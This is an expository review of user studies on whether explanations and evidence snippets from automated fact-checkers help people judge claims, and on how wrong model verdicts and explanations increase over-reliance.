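Preferences are no better than ratings as a guide to whether explanations help people judge claims. In *Explanation Preferences in XAI Fact-Checkers* (2022), 22 participants clearly preferred explanations that used text, gave more detail or imitated human fact-checking. These findings may help designers make a system people want to use, but the participants could have preferred an explanation that misled them.

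### Headlines with predicted stances

Nguyen, Kharosekar and colleagues (2018), in *Believe it or not*, tested a system that predicts whether each article's headline supports or denies a claim, estimates the reputation of its source, and combines these into a verdict. They ran three randomized experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. All three used the same five claims from Emergent, the dataset that contains the Robert Plant story. Participants saw headlines rather than passages from the articles.

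In the first experiment, 58 of the 113 participants saw only the headlines and their sources. The other 55 also saw the predicted stances and reputations. Everyone rated each claim on a five-point scale from "definitely false" to "definitely true", so a rating could be off by up to four points. They then saw the system's verdict and could change their rating.

The stance predictions were right about 70% of the time on average, but the errors were very uneven. The system got 80% of the headlines wrong for one claim, 90% for another and none for two others. Nguyen and colleagues estimated how each additional prediction affected people's error:

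| Each additional stance prediction | Effect on error before the verdict | Effect on error after the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | −0.053 (p = 0.064) | −0.016 (p = 0.523) |
| Wrong | +0.076 (p = 0.014) | +0.063 (p = 0.040) |

With the statistical software's default settings, these numbers are changes in log-odds, so each wrong prediction multiplies the odds of a larger error by exp(0.076), or about 1.08. For the false claim that Tiger Woods was serving a suspension after failing a drug test, participants saw eight wrong predictions and two correct ones. Together, these predictions multiply the odds by exp(8 × 0.076 − 2 × 0.053), or about 1.65.

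The evidence that wrong predictions misled people is fairly good, and stronger than the evidence that correct ones helped. Both estimates rest on only five claims. The Tiger Woods case is especially worrying because many of the articles denied the claim. The system had apparently learned from training articles about a different claim to associate his name with support. People could see the list of headlines, but those who also saw the wrong predictions made larger errors on average.

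In the second experiment, 58 of 109 participants could correct the predicted stances and reputations with sliders and watch the verdict change. The other 51 saw fixed predictions. Participants gained or lost up to 20 points per claim, depending on whether they were right and how confident they were. The group with sliders scored 1.72 points more per claim, but the difference was not significant (standard error 1.23, p = 0.166).

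The sliders seemed to help most on the three claims where the system was less accurate. On the other two, some people with sliders did worse, perhaps because they changed predictions that were already right. Of the people given sliders, 79% used them on the first claim and about 45% on the last three. Those who used them scored no better than those who did not. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that trying the sliders on the first claim may have taught people to question the system later, but they did not test this.

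The third experiment compared versions with and without points, using groups of 50 and 56 participants. Neither performance nor the number of extra claims people chose to check differed significantly. The paper's abstract says that people who could adjust wrong predictions were often able to improve their performance, which the results suggest but do not establish.

### Retrieved passages compared with written explanations

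*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared reading the evidence with reading a language model's summary of it, in a trial with 80 people, 16 in each of five groups. Each person judged 20 claims, half of them true. The claims came from a game in which players write statements based on Wikipedia to fool other players, and each claim needed at least two sentences of evidence to verify.

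One group saw only the claim. Another saw the ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a retriever ranked highest, averaging 188 words each. A third saw a verdict and explanation that GPT-3.5 wrote from those paragraphs. A fourth saw two explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. The last group saw the paragraphs and the single explanation, with citations. The single explanation gave the correct verdict for 78% of the claims. The table shows how often people were right, overall and separately for claims where that verdict was right and where it was wrong.

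| What people saw | All claims | Verdict correct | Verdict wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% | – |
| Paragraphs | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| Explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Explanations for both sides | – | 73% | 56% | – |
| Paragraphs and explanation | – | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |

Paragraphs and explanations raised overall accuracy by about the same amount, and explanations took less than half the time. But when the explanation was wrong, people who read it did worse than people who saw only the claim. People who read the paragraphs instead did not do worse, but they judged only 54% of these claims correctly, slightly better than guessing. The claims GPT-3.5 got wrong were probably harder, and its verdicts were less accurate when the paragraphs did not contain all the necessary evidence.

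People often said they trusted an explanation because it quoted the retrieved passages, even when the quotation or the reasoning was wrong. Quotations can therefore increase over-reliance if readers take their presence as proof that someone has checked the claim. People who rejected a wrong explanation had most often noticed that it contradicted itself. In one case, GPT-3.5 rejected as false a claim about where the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died and was buried, then gave places that matched the claim.

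Showing people the paragraphs along with the explanation did not solve the problem. When the explanation was wrong, people who had both judged 43% of claims correctly, compared with 54% for those who had only the paragraphs. This gap is uncertain because each group had only 16 people, who each saw about four such claims. People spent 2.7 minutes per claim, which suggests that they read the paragraphs, so skipping the evidence is unlikely to be the whole reason for their mistakes.

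Showing people explanations for both sides of a claim reduced over-reliance, but it also made them less accurate when the single explanation would have been correct. GPT-3.5 could often produce a convincing explanation for the wrong side. For the false claim that Joe Torre ranked third in wins among baseball managers, it wrote a supporting explanation that repeated the ranking, although the evidence put him fifth. A snippet copied from the source would at least have kept the correct number.

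GPT-3.5 is an old model, and current ones make fewer mistakes on such claims. If people's accuracy in each column stayed the same, a model with accuracy a would give

- readers of explanations: 0.87a + 0.35(1 − a)
- readers of paragraphs: 0.79a + 0.54(1 − a).

People judge claims equally well with explanations and with paragraphs when the model is right about 70% of the time. If the model were right 95% of the time, people would be right 84% of the time with explanations and 78% with paragraphs, but 95% if they accepted every verdict. A reader can improve on such a model only by catching its errors, and explanations did the most harm in the trial when the model was wrong. These percentages are only an illustration, because the errors of better models may also be harder to spot.

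### Documents inside the interface

A more recent trial, *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), made the evidence easier to reach. In it, 208 people assessed eight claims from professional fact-checking websites. For each claim, participants saw a verdict from Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open language model, and the model's certainty as a percentage. They could open two evidence documents in the same window. They had up to five minutes per claim to choose between using the verdict and doing more research.

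One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, and another saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty. The control group saw only a sentence repeating the verdict and the certainty. The researchers selected the claims so that half of the model's verdicts were wrong.

| | Uncertainty explained | Verdict explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was correct | 71% | 76% | 73% |
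| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 32% | 39% | 36% |
| Opened every document | 55% | 57% | 83% |

Across all groups, people used 73.4% of correct verdicts and 35.7% of wrong ones. If requesting more research counts as the right choice when a verdict is wrong, they chose correctly about 69% of the time ((73.4 + 64.3)/2). Using every verdict would have given 50%, so people could partly tell correct verdicts from wrong ones.

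The type of explanation had no significant effect on how often people used the verdict, whether the verdict was right or wrong. Warren and colleagues see this as a sign that explanations need not cause over-reliance when people can consult the evidence. That is plausible, but every group had the documents, so the trial cannot show what effect they had. The trial was also only large enough to detect medium-sized effects, so it could easily have missed a real increase of a few percentage points, such as the one from 36% to 39%.

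Of the 208 participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. In earlier studies that offered links to outside websites, people clicked on them only 10% to 28% of the time. Convenience probably explains part of the difference, but people paid to check facts may also read more carefully than people scrolling through news.

Participants said they used the evidence in 68% of their decisions and the explanations in 52%. People who trusted the system more tended to use the evidence less (correlation of −0.29). High trust could therefore be a warning sign if it means readers have stopped checking.

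The researchers removed the names of the sources and told participants to treat all the evidence as reasonably reliable. Many participants complained about this, and some tried to guess the sources from the style of the text. They also tended to find passages with statistics more credible, though a false report can contain statistics too. In a 2025 paper by Schmitt and colleagues, about 69% of answers to a question about how people judge news mentioned the source's reputation. A snippet without its source leaves out information that readers consider essential, and many will rely instead on weaker cues such as writing style or the presence of statistics.

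### Other trials of explanations

Lim and Perrault (2023), in *XAI in Automated Fact-Checking?*, tested explanations similar to evidence snippets. They divided 180 people into six groups of 30. Each person rated 12 political headlines, half of them true, that a simulated fact-checker had labeled. One group saw only the label, and another also saw three excerpts from news articles, color-coded by stance. A third group saw the label with social media comments, and the other three saw it with charts or highlighting that showed how much each word of the headline contributed to the prediction.

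On a scale from 1 to 4, agreement with the fact-checker averaged 3.24 with the label alone and 3.31 with excerpts, not a significant difference. Only a SHAP chart, which shows an estimate of how far each word pushed the prediction towards true or false, significantly increased agreement compared with the label alone, to an average of 3.49. The chart contains no outside evidence about the headline, so it probably persuaded people without helping them check anything. None of the explanations significantly changed people's willingness to share the news.

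Lim and Perrault calculated people's agreement with the fact-checker by comparing their answers with the actual truth of each headline. This method works only if the fact-checker's labels were always right. The score therefore can't show whether explanations made people accept wrong labels, although *Show Me the Work* cites the study as evidence that they did.

The group with excerpts was also the only one that agreed more on true headlines than on false ones. This may be because the display always placed a supporting or neutral excerpt at the top, even for false headlines. But the comments were laid out the same way and didn't produce this pattern, so the order can't be the whole explanation.

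Results from other studies are mixed. According to Warren and colleagues, a 2021 study by Linder and others found that explanations based on examples or highlighted words had little effect on how accurately people judged claims. *Understanding the Role of Explanation Modality in AI-assisted Decision-making* (Robbemond, Inel and Gadiraju, 2022) found that people performed better with graphical explanations accompanied by text or audio than with graphical explanations alone.

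*Machine Learning Explanations to Prevent Overtrust in Fake News Detection* (Mohseni, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports a more encouraging result from several controlled studies. Explanations helped participants form an appropriate idea of how the AI worked, and participants adjusted their trust to the limits they perceived. This should help people reject wrong verdicts if they perceive the AI's limits correctly.

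### When a snippet makes the answer cheap to check

Fok and Weld offer a theory of why explanations so often disappoint. Their argument has four steps:

1. A person can improve on an AI only by telling its right answers from its wrong ones.
2. Knowing how the AI reached an answer rarely achieves this. It can be wrong for reasons that look sensible, or right for reasons that look bad.
3. Checking an answer separates the two, but it saves effort only if it takes less work than solving the problem from scratch.
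4. An explanation therefore helps to the extent that it makes the answer cheap to verify.

Their main example is a maze in which an AI says that a path to the exit exists. Without an explanation, a person has to solve the maze to check this, but if the AI draws the path, the person can follow it in seconds. Even a poor AI can be useful if its explanations let people check its answers. Suppose a person is right about 80% of image classification problems, and an AI is right about 10% but gives explanations that always reveal whether its answer is correct. The person accepts the AI's correct answers and solves the rest alone, for an expected accuracy of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%.

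As evidence, Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier studies. They judge that the explanations let people verify the AI's answer in five of them, and in all five, people and AI together did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three it also happened without the explanations. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, apparently knowing the results, so the pattern needs confirmation from studies that classify explanations in advance.

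They consider a highlighted passage one of the rare good cases if it answers a simple factual question and comes from a trusted source. For the answer that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm, a sentence stating his birthplace is enough. For the answer that a film review is positive, a highlighted line of praise is not, because the rest of the review may be negative. Evidence snippets in fact-checking can resemble either case:

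| Claim | Snippet | Is reading the snippet enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Neptune has more than 13 moons | A sentence stating that it has 14 known moons | Yes, if the source is reliable |
| Only one spacecraft has visited Neptune | A description of Voyager 2's visit | No, since another spacecraft may have visited too |
| A windmill can never produce the energy used to build it | "will 'never generate' the energy invested" | No, the words come from a headline denying that a professor said this |
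| Robert Plant ripped up an $800 million contract | The Mirror's headline | No, the reader has to find out whether the Mirror was right |

The first two claims are halves of a single claim in the trial by Si and colleagues. The word "only" makes the second half much harder to verify, because no passage about Voyager 2 can rule out other visits, though finding a second visit would refute the claim. Fok and Weld make a similar point about mazes, where a drawn path that runs into a wall does not prove that no path exists. Similarly, a bad snippet is a reason to doubt the system's answer but does not show that the claim is false.

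One of the explanations that Warren and colleagues showed to participants includes the windmill fragment. The method had extracted it as text that agrees with the claim, and the explanation lists it as a reason to be less certain that the claim is false. Like other misleading partial quotations, the fragment leaves out text that would have corrected it, in this case the rest of the headline.

The Mirror's headline is enough to verify the article's stance, but not the verdict. To verify a verdict, readers should open the source unless all of the following are true:

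- they already have good reason to trust the source
- the snippet covers every part of the claim, including dates, amounts and words like "only"
- it is clear who is speaking, and whether the source is stating or just reporting the information
- no likely qualification in the surrounding text would change the answer.

Even people who open the source sometimes misjudge a claim. Nguyen and colleagues used the claim that the police officer leading the Charlie Hebdo investigation had killed himself. No article in their collection denied it, but the journalists who compiled the data had judged it false because the reports exaggerated the event. One participant, apparently referring to this claim, had followed the links to check the sources and was still completely sure it was true.

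The trial by Si and colleagues shows how much the effort of checking matters. The paragraphs readers received usually contained all the evidence, but readers had to find it in almost 1,900 words, and they were less accurate than GPT-3.5 alone, which scored 78%. A good two-sentence snippet would make checking much faster but could leave out something important. A trial could measure this trade-off by giving different groups the same evidence as snippets, as snippets with surrounding text, and as full documents.

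Fok and Weld also argue that faithfulness matters less than verifiability for a single decision. They accept that faithful explanations may help people understand an AI's abilities over time, which is a major exception for fact-checkers who use the same system every day.

### What professional fact-checkers ask for

Most of these trials tested members of the public. For *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein interviewed ten fact-checking professionals from five continents in 2024. Eight worked for fact-checking organizations and two were freelance investigative journalists. The researchers asked them how they had checked a recent claim, which automated tools they used, and what those tools would need to explain. The study did not test whether providing those explanations would make anyone more accurate.

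The fact-checkers wanted explanations that would let them replicate the check. Such an explanation should trace the model's reasoning, refer to specific evidence, and point out uncertainty and missing information.

Snippets are most useful for providing specific evidence. An exact quotation with a link, date and source lets a fact-checker find the passage and assess it in context.

A snippet is at most one of the model's inputs, so it cannot show how the model reached its verdict. Written steps like ProoFVer's can show more of the reasoning, and a system that weights articles by source could display the weights.

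Snippets can convey some of the uncertainty about a verdict. If the system shows the strongest passages on both sides, readers can see that the evidence conflicts, but not how likely the verdict is to be right, which the system has to state separately. In the trial by Warren and colleagues, people used 63% of the verdicts when the model's certainty was above 50% and 47% when it was below, so they do pay attention to such numbers. But the researchers made half of the verdicts wrong at both levels of certainty. Using the number would have improved people's decisions only if the model had been right more often when it was more certain.

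Missing information is the hardest to convey because a snippet can only show something the system found. A system could divide the claim into parts and list the parts for which it found no passage. For the claim that the director of *Legend* is English, it could show the passages about Brian Helgeland and add that it had not identified which film called *Legend* the claim is about.
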